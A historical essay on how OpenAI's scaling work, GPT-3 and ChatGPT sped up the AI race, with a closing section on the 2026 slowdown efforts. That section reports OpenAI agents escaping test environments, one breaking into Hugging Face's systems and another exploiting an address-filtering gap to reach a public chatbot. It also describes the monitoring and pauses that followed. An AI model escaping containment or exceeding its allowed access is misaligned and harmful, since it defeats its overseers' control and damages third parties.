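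All the models in this section use the transformer, which was invented at Google and published in 2017 by Noam Shazeer and seven other Google researchers (International Business Times, *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*). Earlier language programs mostly read text one token at a time and compressed what they had read into a running summary. A transformer instead lets each token draw information directly from earlier ones, giving more weight to those that matter most. In "The dog chased the cat until it got tired", for example, "it" can draw on both "dog" and "cat". During training, a transformer can also process all the tokens in a passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. This made it practical to train much larger models on much more text.

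OpenAI published its first transformer language model, GPT, in June 2018. Four months later, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presented a Google model about three times as large. The paper cited GPT and changed its training task, so that BERT predicted hidden words from the text on both sides. This helped BERT set records on eleven language tests but made it less suitable for generating text. OpenAI kept next-word prediction for GPT-2, which it published in February 2019. That October, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) presented Google's T5, which had up to 11 billion parameters.

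### A formula for getting better

In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported what happened when OpenAI trained many transformers of very different sizes. The smallest had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion. The loss depended mainly on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of compute. The model's shape, such as whether it had many narrow layers or a few wide ones, hardly mattered. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data, they found that the loss was about

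L(N) = (N₀/N)ᵃ,

where N₀ is 8.8 × 10¹³ and a is 0.076. This is a power law, in which multiplying the size by a given factor always reduces the loss by the same percentage. Each doubling of the size reduces it by about 5%.

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, so N₀/N is about 58,700, and raising this to the power 0.076 gives a loss of 2.30. For a model with 175 billion parameters, N₀/N is about 503 and the loss is 1.60. The formula predicts that making the model 117 times as large will typically raise the probability it gives the correct token from about 10% to about 20%. This was a bold extrapolation from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and it assumes that the larger model gets enough text and training.

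Kaplan and colleagues found a similar law for compute, with an exponent of only 0.050. Ten times as much compute reduces the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that with exponents this small, huge increases in compute may bring only modest reductions in loss, and warns that such a law describes the range in which people have measured it and is not a universal theorem. So in 2020 a sceptic and an enthusiast could draw opposite conclusions from the same graph about whether to spend money on more compute.

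The scaling laws removed one large risk, because a company could train a few small models cheaply and estimate how well a large one would predict text before paying for it. But no one could use the laws to predict what a model with a loss of 1.6 would be able to do.

Others noticed the pattern before OpenAI. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) credits Joel Hestness and colleagues with showing in 2017 that performance often improves predictably with size, data and compute. They worked at Baidu, which had bid for Hinton in 2012. The finding was therefore public more than two years before OpenAI's paper. Some people who believed in scaling would also have worked on AI without OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who guided the OpenAI project, had earlier worked at Baidu and Google. But elsewhere he would have had to persuade someone to pay for large experiments, whereas OpenAI's leaders had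 believed in them since Sutskever's memos of 2017.

### GPT-3 and the models that followed

OpenAI tested the idea with GPT-3, which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training a transformer takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training GPT-3 therefore took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³, operations. OpenAI ran them on a cluster that Microsoft provided.

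Before GPT-3, researchers usually retrained a language model on thousands of examples for each new task. With GPT-3, they could instead write a few examples into the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and the model would continue the pattern. It answered 64% of a set of trivia questions correctly with no examples and 71% with several. The higher score was a record, even counting models trained specifically for the task. Larger models also tended to gain more from the examples than smaller ones did. GPT-3 still did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

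The table compares OpenAI's models with those of Google and DeepMind. A dash marks a missing figure or date.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Training compute (operations) | Trained | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | OpenAI | 0.1 | about 8 × 10¹⁹ | – | June 2018 |
| BERT | Google | 0.35 | 5.3 × 10²⁰ | – | October 2018 |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 | – | – | February 2019 |
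| T5 | Google | 11 | 3.3 × 10²² | – | October 2019 |
| Meena | Google | 2.6 | about 1.1 × 10²³ | – | January 2020 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 | 3.1 × 10²³ | – | May 2020 |
| LaMDA | Google | 137 | about 3.5 × 10²³ | – | announced May 2021, paper January 2022 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | 5.0 × 10²³ | November–December 2020 | December 2021 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 | 5.9 × 10²³ | – | March 2022 |
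| PaLM | Google | 540 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | – | April 2022 |

OpenAI gave the compute for GPT when it announced the model, and Brown and colleagues calculated it for BERT, T5 and GPT-3. The figures for Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM come from the same rule of six operations. PaLM's size and its 780 billion tokens come from *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023). DeepMind's own figure for Gopher, 6.3 × 10²³, is higher because it includes calculations repeated to save memory. Meena's figure is an outside estimate. Google reported in *LaMDA* (2022) that it trained the model on 1,024 of its chips for 57.7 days, and the table assumes that they ran at a little over half their top speed.

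### How far ahead was OpenAI?

Google caught up quickly with OpenAI's earlier models. BERT came four months after GPT, T5 came eight months after GPT-2, and each was larger than the OpenAI model it followed. GPT-3 took longer to match. Google announced LaMDA a year after GPT-3, and DeepMind didn't announce Gopher until December 2021, more than eighteen months after GPT-3. DeepMind had finished training Gopher a year earlier, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3.

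OpenAI's true lead over DeepMind was longer than seven months, because it had finished GPT-3 some time before publishing the paper. One of its employees later said the company had deliberately held the paper back for months. The lead was probably nine to fourteen months, measured between the dates when the two labs finished their models.

OpenAI's lead over DeepMind and Google does not measure how much it sped them up, because they built their models after seeing GPT-3, and following a published result is quicker than finding it unaided. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large training run costs $10 million and would be worth $50 million if it worked. A manager who gives it a 10% chance expects a return of $5 million and turns it down. Once a competitor has shown that it works, the chance might be 90% and the expected return $45 million, so the manager approves it. The researchers no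 longer have to persuade the manager that the approach could work. They also know roughly how large a model to build and can skip designs that others have ruled out.

Gopher, a DeepMind language model, shows how much of OpenAI's work a competitor could reuse. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021) states that Gopher used the design of GPT-2 with two modifications. DeepMind trained it on 300 billion tokens with a context window of 2,048 tokens, as OpenAI had for GPT-3. The paper also states that GPT-3 had achieved in practice the gains that scaling laws predicted. Karpathy had warned in 2018 that a small laboratory's publications might help Google for free, and Gopher is a clear case. According to Fortune (2021), Gopher was much more accurate than existing large models on many tasks, especially specialised questions in science and the humanities.

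DeepMind also copied OpenAI's mistake. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. Under their formulas, ten times the compute called for a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Kaplan's team had extrapolated from an early stage of training, which made large models with little data look better than they were. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that model size and data should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times for ten times the compute.

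The new rule works out at roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than two and Gopher about one. OpenAI could have made better use of GPT-3's compute by training a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla followed the rule and beat Gopher on a wide range of tests with the same compute budget and a quarter of the parameters. So OpenAI's publications sped others up by showing that size mattered, but they also led several companies to build models that were too large for their data. DeepMind corrected this mistake less than two years after GPT-3, so it clearly had people who could do such research.

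### Why DeepMind did not build GPT-3

Hassabis had long doubted that language was the way to AGI. His founding business plan for DeepMind listed the idea that language is intelligence expressed as one of the "mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses." Mallaby asked him about this repeatedly after ChatGPT came out, and Hassabis gave two reasons.

The first was that words would not be enough to teach a machine about the world. Someone who had read all of Wikipedia but had never picked anything up would not know what it is like for a glass to be heavy, he thought. An intelligent machine would therefore have to act, either in a robot's body or in a simulation. He now thinks that language contains more of the world than he had assumed. He also told Mallaby that chatbots learn about the world indirectly from the people companies hire to test them. That may be true of ChatGPT, but GPT-3 was already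 impressive in 2020, and it had learned from text alone, without feedback from testers.

Hassabis had also expected human life to be too varied for any realistic amount of text to capture. He would have guessed that describing all possible human behaviour might take 10⁵⁰ bits. Yet the roughly fourteen trillion words on the internet seem to cover most of it, and he calls language models "unreasonably effective". Anyone who believed his original estimate would have seen almost no point in making a language model a hundred times larger. Hassabis gave this account afterwards, but the business plan shows that his doubts were long-standing.

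DeepMind was also doing well with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a reward, such as winning a game. Most of its famous programs used this method. AlphaGo had won its matches this way, and the method fitted Hassabis's belief that intelligence comes from acting. He and his colleagues tended to look down on OpenAI's work as brute-force engineering.

In *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, a former DeepMind employee attributes the failure to build it to the way the laboratory worked. Researchers can tell when they have solved Go or protein folding, but nobody could say in advance how good GPT-3 had to be to count as a success, and tests of question answering did not capture how uncanny it felt to use. DeepMind also judged its work largely by papers in leading journals and conferences, where reviewers often reject large engineering projects for lack of novelty.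 OpenAI put more engineers and fewer established academics on GPT-3 and was willing to risk a lot of money without knowing whether the result would be useful. It also had more to gain, because many people in 2019 thought it had no clear direction.

These explanations are plausible, and all of them suggest that DeepMind was slow because of what its leaders believed and rewarded. Such beliefs can last for years if nothing challenges them, so GPT-3 may have saved DeepMind much more than seven months. But not everyone at DeepMind shared these beliefs. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, has said that colleagues began scaling up language models for research on communication and alignment soon after he arrived. GPT-3 then added what he called "an organizational push". If he is right, DeepMind would have built something like Gopher without GPT-3, though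 probably later and perhaps smaller.

### What Google already had

Defenders of OpenAI reply that Google had everything it needed to build GPT-3. It had invented the transformer and designed its own AI chips. Google Brain also owned about 100,000 GPUs, if Sutskever's guess in 2017 was right. If each could do five trillion useful operations a second, together they could have done all the calculation needed to train GPT-3 in about a week. In practice, nobody could have split one training run among so many chips, but Google clearly had plenty of computing power.

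Google had also begun to reach a conclusion close to OpenAI's. In the same month as OpenAI's scaling laws paper, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) presented Google's chatbot Meena. People judged whether its replies were sensible and specific, and the full version scored 79%, compared with 86% for humans. Versions of Meena that were better at predicting the next token also did better in conversation, and the paper suggested that better prediction alone might bring it to the human level. Meena's training used about a third as much compute as GPT-3's, although Google used it to run a small model through the same text many times.

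Shazeer, who helped build Meena, predicted in a memo that it could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars. Google's executives refused to release Meena because of concerns about safety and fairness, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that International Business Times cites. Shazeer left in 2021 to start his own company. Google therefore had researchers who believed in large language models as strongly as anyone at OpenAI did, but did not let the public use what they made.

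Other companies were also scaling up their models. Before GPT-3, the two largest models of its kind outside Google and OpenAI were Nvidia's, with 8 billion parameters, and Microsoft's, with 17 billion. From BERT in October 2018 to Microsoft's model in February 2020, the largest model outside OpenAI grew about fiftyfold, doubling roughly every three months. At that rate, someone else would have reached 175 billion parameters around the end of 2020, about half a year after GPT-3. But such rapid growth was easy while models were cheap, and continuing it would soon have required someone to approve a budget of many millions of dollars for a single experiment. OpenAI was the first to do so.

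The reply is a reason to lower the estimate of how much time OpenAI saved, but not to zero. DeepMind did not finish training Gopher, a comparable model, until December 2020, even with the GPT-3 paper to read, and it would hardly have been faster without it. A reasonable guess is that OpenAI brought large, general language models forward by about a year, with a plausible range of six months to two years. For the public and smaller companies, the difference was probably closer to two years. DeepMind kept Gopher to itself for a year even when it had a competitor to impress, and Google kept LaMDA from the public. GPT-3, by contrast, very likely prompted the start-up AI21 Labs to build its own model by 2021, since that model was close to GPT-3 in size, at 178 billion parameters.

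A year's head start for language models could bring AGI forward by more or less than a year. Much of the head start will disappear if later progress has to wait for something that OpenAI did not affect, such as new chip factories. It could grow if GPT-3 attracted money and people that would otherwise have gone into other fields.

### Did early scaling use up spare compute?

Some people who accept that OpenAI sped up the development of language models think this made the world safer. They argue that computers become cheaper and more plentiful every year, whether or not anyone trains large models on them. If nobody does, spare compute accumulates (an "overhang"), and the first developer to see that scaling works can use it all at once. Progress is more gradual if someone starts early.

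Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the usual experiment takes one unit of compute, while the largest that a rich company could afford takes 100 units in 2020 and doubles each year. If a company starts running the largest experiments in 2020, capabilities jump once and then grow steadily as the experiments reach 1,600 units in 2024. If nobody tries until 2024, experiments jump straight from one unit to 1,600. The most powerful system arrives in 2024 either way, but in the first case people have had four years to study its weaker predecessors, write laws and find out what goes wrong. Early scaling would then have brought forward the first large models but not the dangerous ones.

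The history of language models gives some support to the argument that early scaling gave researchers more time to prepare. PaLM, released in 2022, used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, released in 2020. If nobody had scaled up before 2022, the first large language model could have been as powerful as PaLM, and researchers would have missed two years of experience with weaker models. It may also have helped that OpenAI, which was poorer than Google, discovered that scaling worked. A rich company that makes such a discovery in secret can immediately build a much larger model, before outsiders know to prepare.

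But the example assumes that the same amount of compute is available in 2024 in both cases, which is doubtful. When GPT-3 worked, it gave companies a reason to spend more on chips and chipmakers a reason to produce more. If early success raised the largest experiment companies could afford to run in 2024 from 1,600 units to 5,000, that year's most powerful system would be stronger than it would have been without OpenAI, and dangerous systems would arrive sooner. Early success also attracts researchers, who find ways to get more out of the same chips, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla.

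GPT-3 hardly reduced the compute overhang. If Google's 2017 chips could have trained it in about a week, much spare compute was left in 2020, and PaLM used only some of it. OpenAI also published its discovery, so Google could start building larger models almost at once, and it mattered less that a poorer company had made the discovery.

Another objection is that developers cannot use a huge stock of compute overnight. DeepMind had to divide Gopher among 4,096 chips because one chip's memory could hold only a tiny part of it, and engineers need experience with smaller systems before they can make such a large one work. A late start would therefore probably have led to a few years of rapid growth rather than a single jump. This makes a late start less dangerous than the argument implies, which reduces the benefit of an early one.

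The argument also depends on what people do with the extra warning. Having GPT-3 in 2020 was a benefit because safety researchers can learn things from a real language model that they could not learn by thinking about one. But some preparations, such as training specialists or negotiating treaties, take years no matter how good the available models are. Someone who thinks these preparations matter most would rather have had the extra year before companies knew that scaling worked.

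## ChatGPT, Google's response and the spread to more laboratories, 2022 to 2026

By the autumn of 2022 at least three laboratories besides OpenAI had chatbots that the public could not use. Google had LaMDA, and DeepMind had described Sparrow in September. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had started the year before, had built an early version of Claude over the summer. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Within five months Google had launched a competitor, decided to accept more risk in its AI products and merged its two main laboratories. After that it was hard to deny that AI companies were racing, and people argued instead about who was to blame and whether the public had at least gained an early warning.

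### A demonstration nobody expected to matter

ChatGPT was a small technical step. OpenAI took a successor to GPT-3 and trained it to imitate conversations that people had written. People then ranked several of its answers from best to worst, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that DeepMind had borrowed in 2017, to adjust the chatbot to give answers that the second model scored highly. In its launch post, which Longterm Wiki has preserved, OpenAI called ChatGPT a free research preview and asked for feedback on its strengths and weaknesses.

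Brockman told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by" ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Atlantic reported that many OpenAI employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch (excerpted in Willison, 2023). Others bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

Mallaby reports that OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. Briefly's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT and doubled in size. The result was pure chaos*, a summary of another account, also mentions rumours about Anthropic. According to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, Altman wanted to beat competitors and see how people used the tool, although some staff doubted that it was ready. These accounts are consistent, but they may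 all come from the same few employees. ChatGPT had impressed few of its makers, so OpenAI had little to lose by releasing it, and even a weak rumour could have determined the date.

If Mallaby is right, OpenAI was racing in the strict sense, and the rival it feared was Anthropic, which existed only because people had left OpenAI. Seven years earlier, OpenAI's founders had wanted it to be a counterweight to Google.

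### Why the others had waited

Google's executives had held back the chatbot Meena over concerns about safety and fairness, but the company also had more to lose than OpenAI. Google earns most of its money from advertisements, many of them next to search results, and a chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for them. False answers would also embarrass Google more than they would a start-up. Its caution was therefore partly self-interest, which would become a reason to release a chatbot once a rival's threatened the search business.

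Anthropic had less to protect. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as a "costly signal", an action that shows good faith because it requires a sacrifice. In the paper's account, Anthropic gave up publicity and customers that it could not win back later, which showed it was willing to avoid a frantic contest. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time.

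But a signal only works if the rival receives it. OpenAI's staff had apparently heard about Anthropic's chatbot but not that Anthropic meant to hold it back. Secrecy made restraint harder, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, though here OpenAI feared a release that nobody was planning. A public promise to wait might have removed OpenAI's reason to hurry, and Anthropic would have given up nothing extra by making one.

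On 1 October 2022, Altman wrote to OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do so before the start-up Stability AI or someone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models, and wrote that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came out in Musk's lawsuit, and Willison (2026) published the passage.

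In 2015 Altman defended openness as a way of spreading power, but in 2022 he proposed giving a model away so that fewer people could compete. The idea makes economic sense, since investors are reluctant to fund what others give away, and in most models of racing, fewer competitors would mean less risk. But the plan would also have given a fairly capable model to everyone, careful or not. OpenAI did not then release an open language model until August 2025, by which time Meta and several Chinese companies had been giving away models better than GPT-3 for years.

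### Google's "code red" and OpenAI's

The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had stepped back from running the company but returned for meetings about how to respond. OpenAI's work had therefore brought Page back into Google's decisions about AI, after his attitude to AI had helped persuade Musk to found OpenAI. In January 2023 the newspaper reported that Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted when releasing AI and would speed up its reviews. This is unusually direct evidence of a company lowering its standards because of a competitor, though those standards mostly concerned false or offensive answers rather than loss of control over AGI.

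Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day Microsoft, which had just agreed to invest about $10 billion more in OpenAI, presented a version of its Bing search engine that used an OpenAI model. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. Neither product was ready. Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong in Google's own advertisement, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing's chatbot told a reporter to leave his spouse. Google still opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude.

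On 20 April Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. Mallaby says that at about that time Hassabis, who had hoped to slow down near AGI, told him that this was wartime and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026) words the remark slightly differently and dates it to the week ChatGPT went viral, five months earlier.

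The merger gave Hassabis something like the large, unified team he had once wanted, but Google merged the laboratories to catch up with a competitor. The merger also ended any hope of DeepMind becoming independent of Google. Hassabis and Suleyman had earlier secured a $1 billion pledge from Reid Hoffman towards a separation, and their lawyers and bankers had worked on the plan for three years, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*. The combined laboratory released its first Gemini models on 6 December 2023.

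Google could announce Bard within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release because it already had LaMDA. Bard is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT made Google release chatbots sooner, but not that it made Google's AI more capable. Gemini is better evidence that it did, because Google built it by pooling chips and researchers that had been split between its two laboratories. Mallaby concludes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled." Without ChatGPT, Google would still have built larger models, as it had with PaLM, but probably with less money and urgency.

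By the end of 2025 Gemini had become so good that OpenAI declared a "code red" of its own, and Altman told his staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. Axios reported that OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, while Google could pay for its AI largely out of its profits. OpenAI had partly succeeded as a counterweight to Google, since neither company controlled the field, but each had used the other's success as a reason to hurry.

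### The laboratories that followed

Dario Amodei and several colleagues, including some who had worked on the scaling laws and GPT-3, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic raised $580 million in April 2022, and by February 2023 Google had invested $300 million for a stake of around 10%, according to AIPressRoom. Google's response to OpenAI thus included funding a company started by former OpenAI staff.

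Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he thought a careful company could reduce the total risk. Competitors would copy its safety methods, and would have to match its good practices to attract staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they preferred Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in whatever the reason was. He calls this a "race to the top". OpenAI's founders made much the same argument about Google, but Amodei is franker about the drawback. He admits that a company has most influence when it leads, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

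Anthropic's record suggests that a company can be careful about what it releases and still push its rivals to build faster. Amodei once said on a podcast that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building much bigger models than others (quoted in rahulxyz, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*). In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which it presented as better than GPT-4. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at attacking computer systems. *The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE at the University of Maryland, describes how Anthropic gave selected companies access first so that they could strengthen their defences.

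Anthropic would very probably not have existed in 2021 without OpenAI. Its founders had learned how to scale up language models at OpenAI, and they left because they disagreed with the company's direction. Amodei was already working on AI risk at Google in 2016, so he might have started a laboratory eventually, but he would have had no GPT-3 to show investors.

Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He had fallen out with OpenAI and wanted a competitor to both it and Google. But he had wanted to counter Google since he tried to buy DeepMind in 2013. Even without OpenAI, he would quite likely have funded an AGI laboratory to compete with DeepMind, perhaps well before 2023 and with himself in control from the start.

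Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, half a year after he and other board members had briefly dismissed Altman. He then founded Safe Superintelligence with two partners, and they said they would sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. Of all the new laboratories, theirs is most like Hassabis's secluded research centre, but it still adds a competitor to the race. Without OpenAI, Sutskever would most likely have stayed at Google.

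Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines in February 2025 and raised $2 billion within months. Her chief scientist was John Schulman, whom DeepMind had tried to hire when OpenAI was new. Of the four laboratories, hers is the least likely to have existed without OpenAI, because Murati became known there and investors were paying for what she and her colleagues had learned there.

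Not all these companies are extra competitors that OpenAI created, since Google's researchers also left to start their own. Shazeer co-founded Character.AI in 2021, Suleyman co-founded Inflection in 2022, and a former DeepMind researcher helped found Mistral in Paris in 2023. Some of the people who worked at OpenAI would also have left Google to start companies, but they would have found it harder to raise billions if GPT-3 and ChatGPT had not shown what a small team could do. The same is probably true of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese laboratories that started in 2023.

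### Did ChatGPT buy time to prepare?

The best case for ChatGPT's release is that it made people take the dangers of AI seriously. The AI researcher Sasha Luccioni recalled in FA Magazine's *The Year ChatGPT Changed Almost Everything* that people at business conferences used to ask her what AI was, but a year later they were worried about whether it would "take over the world". In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Few politicians had shown any interest in AI safety in November 2022, but a year later Britain held the first international summit on it and set up a government institute to test advanced models.

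The public got this warning more because OpenAI decided to release a chatbot than because of any new capability, since most of the technology was two years old. If Google had been alone, it might have kept its chatbots private until they were much stronger, or added them to its products so gradually that nobody was alarmed.

Everyone would have noticed AI sooner or later, so what matters is how long before AGI they noticed. In a hypothetical case, chatbots appear in 2022 and AGI in 2028, which leaves six years to prepare, and without OpenAI chatbots would have appeared in 2024. If AGI would still have come in 2028, OpenAI gave people two extra years to prepare. If AGI would have come in 2030, people have six years either way, and OpenAI only made everything happen two years earlier. If the boom also sped up later progress, so that AGI would otherwise have come in 2031, OpenAI left people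 with one year less to prepare.

As with GPT-3 and spare compute, which of these is closest to the truth depends on whether an early success speeds up later progress. Chatbots are so useful that they attract the money to develop their successors, and this would have been true whenever they arrived. So OpenAI seems more likely to have brought most of the dates forward together than to have left the date of AGI unchanged.

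People who follow AI risk disagree widely about how much OpenAI brought forward the first release of a chatbot like ChatGPT. Some thought in early 2023 that Google had been about six months from releasing one. Others guessed that it would have come three to seven years later if OpenAI had not bet on scaling. The higher guesses are hard to reconcile with Google's chatbots Meena and LaMDA, which it had built by 2021.

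The years before chatbots may also have been less useful for alignment research than the years after. Much early research concerned imagined systems that would follow instructions so literally that the results were disastrous, but language models turned out to be fairly good at understanding what people mean. If most of that early research was a dead end, more time for it would have achieved little.

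Amodei (2026) goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because the models could not yet deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks the models of 2026 have so much to teach that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He ran an AI company in 2023 and had commercial reasons to oppose a pause, but the argument is reasonable. However, it weakens the early-warning case. If the models of 2023 were too primitive to be worth studying, then having the ChatGPT of 2022 two years sooner taught safety researchers very little. The valuable time is between the first models worth studying and the first really dangerous ones, and Amodei thinks AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer of 2026.

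Political preparation is different, because governments can begin once they have a reason to worry, even without a dangerous model to study. The release of ChatGPT probably brought this preparation forward, but governments wasted part of the gain. In January 2025, for example, President Trump revoked the order on AI safety that President Biden had issued fifteen months earlier.

### Rivals try to slow down

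In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI admitted to "great cost and delays" in its research, and estimated that monitoring alone required about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

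OpenAI then released its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that he thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In *An Alien Mind*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Pachocki as promising that OpenAI will hold back alone if it must, and warning that this won't be enough.

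*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told employees he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Amodei then proposed a three-step plan. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees, a step Anthropic accepted at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, those countries' governments would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Altman and Musk, who had faced each other in court that spring, both welcomed the plan. Karpf did not think the industry should police itself, least of all under the guidance of the company that was winning.

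On 20 September another OpenAI agent escaped the closed environment where it was supposed to be searching for information. It found a gap in the filtering of internet address requests and used it to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Three days later Altman told the United Nations Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable and that the world needed common standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). On 28 September OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

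The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Three weeks later, Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had tightened its security and barred internet access during training.

A company with strong rivals can therefore stop for a while, contrary to the most pessimistic theories of racing. Anthropic also held back some of its work instead of simply using the opportunity to get ahead. After its own security failures that summer, it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to the same Beijing report. Perhaps the companies were moving towards the restrained equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model, now that AI had begun to look dangerous.

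But OpenAI's pause lasted eleven days, whereas the lone laboratory in Gan's model takes years longer than competing ones. OpenAI paused mainly to repair its own containment, and it was so short of computing power that month that it had stopped selling its most expensive subscription to new customers. rahulxyz points out that the laboratories kept releasing stronger models after calling for a slower pace, as they had after the 2023 extinction statement.

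The companies' calls for outside limits make sense if each company would prefer everyone to slow down but would lose by slowing down alone. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government help. The American government was reluctant to provide it. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said "We can't pause" because the Chinese would not. In China, Huxiu's commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) argued that a slowdown would keep countries that were behind from ever catching up, and that international standards would write America's lead into law. It advised China to keep its own pace. Each position reinforces the other. In November Amodei still called a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

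DeepMind on its own could have stopped for longer without losing customers to OpenAI. It would still have had to worry about China, although Chinese laboratories might have been further behind without ChatGPT to copy. The public would also have been less certain to hear about an escape, because Google might have kept quiet about it, whereas in 2026 several companies were competing to look responsible.

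### How much goes back to 2015?

OpenAI's founders made the 2019 Microsoft deal and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 possible, but not inevitable. The company could have stayed small and concentrated on safety research, and Altman could have delayed the release.

If OpenAI had waited to release ChatGPT, the boom would probably have been delayed by less than a year, because another company would soon have had a success. Anthropic had a chatbot ready, and Character.AI had opened a test version of its own in September. Meta had put a scientific language model, Galactica, online two weeks before ChatGPT, but took it down after three days of criticism.

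The Microsoft deal mattered more. It paid for GPT-3's computers and gave a company with a search engine access to OpenAI's models. Google might have tolerated a clever chatbot from a nonprofit for some time, but it could not ignore a threat to search, its main source of income. If OpenAI had turned Microsoft down in 2019, it would have needed another rich partner to train GPT-3 in 2020, and it had spent two years looking for one.

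If OpenAI had not been founded, there would have been no GPT-3, no ChatGPT and probably no Anthropic. Google would have had the best chatbots and little reason to release them. The public boom might have begun roughly two years later, unless Musk or someone else had started a similar laboratory in the meantime. The founding had a larger effect than either of the later decisions, because its effect includes most of theirs.

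The founders could not have known this. Suppose that in 2015 OpenAI had a one in three chance of ever raising billions of dollars, and a 50% chance of setting off a public race if it did. Founding it then added about 17 percentage points to the probability of such a race, and its leaders raised that probability to 50% by taking Microsoft's money in 2019. On these invented figures, the 2019 decision increased the risk more. By then they also knew much more about what AGI would cost and who else was trying to build it. But Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were there on all three occasions, and Altman had intended from the start to reach AGI first.

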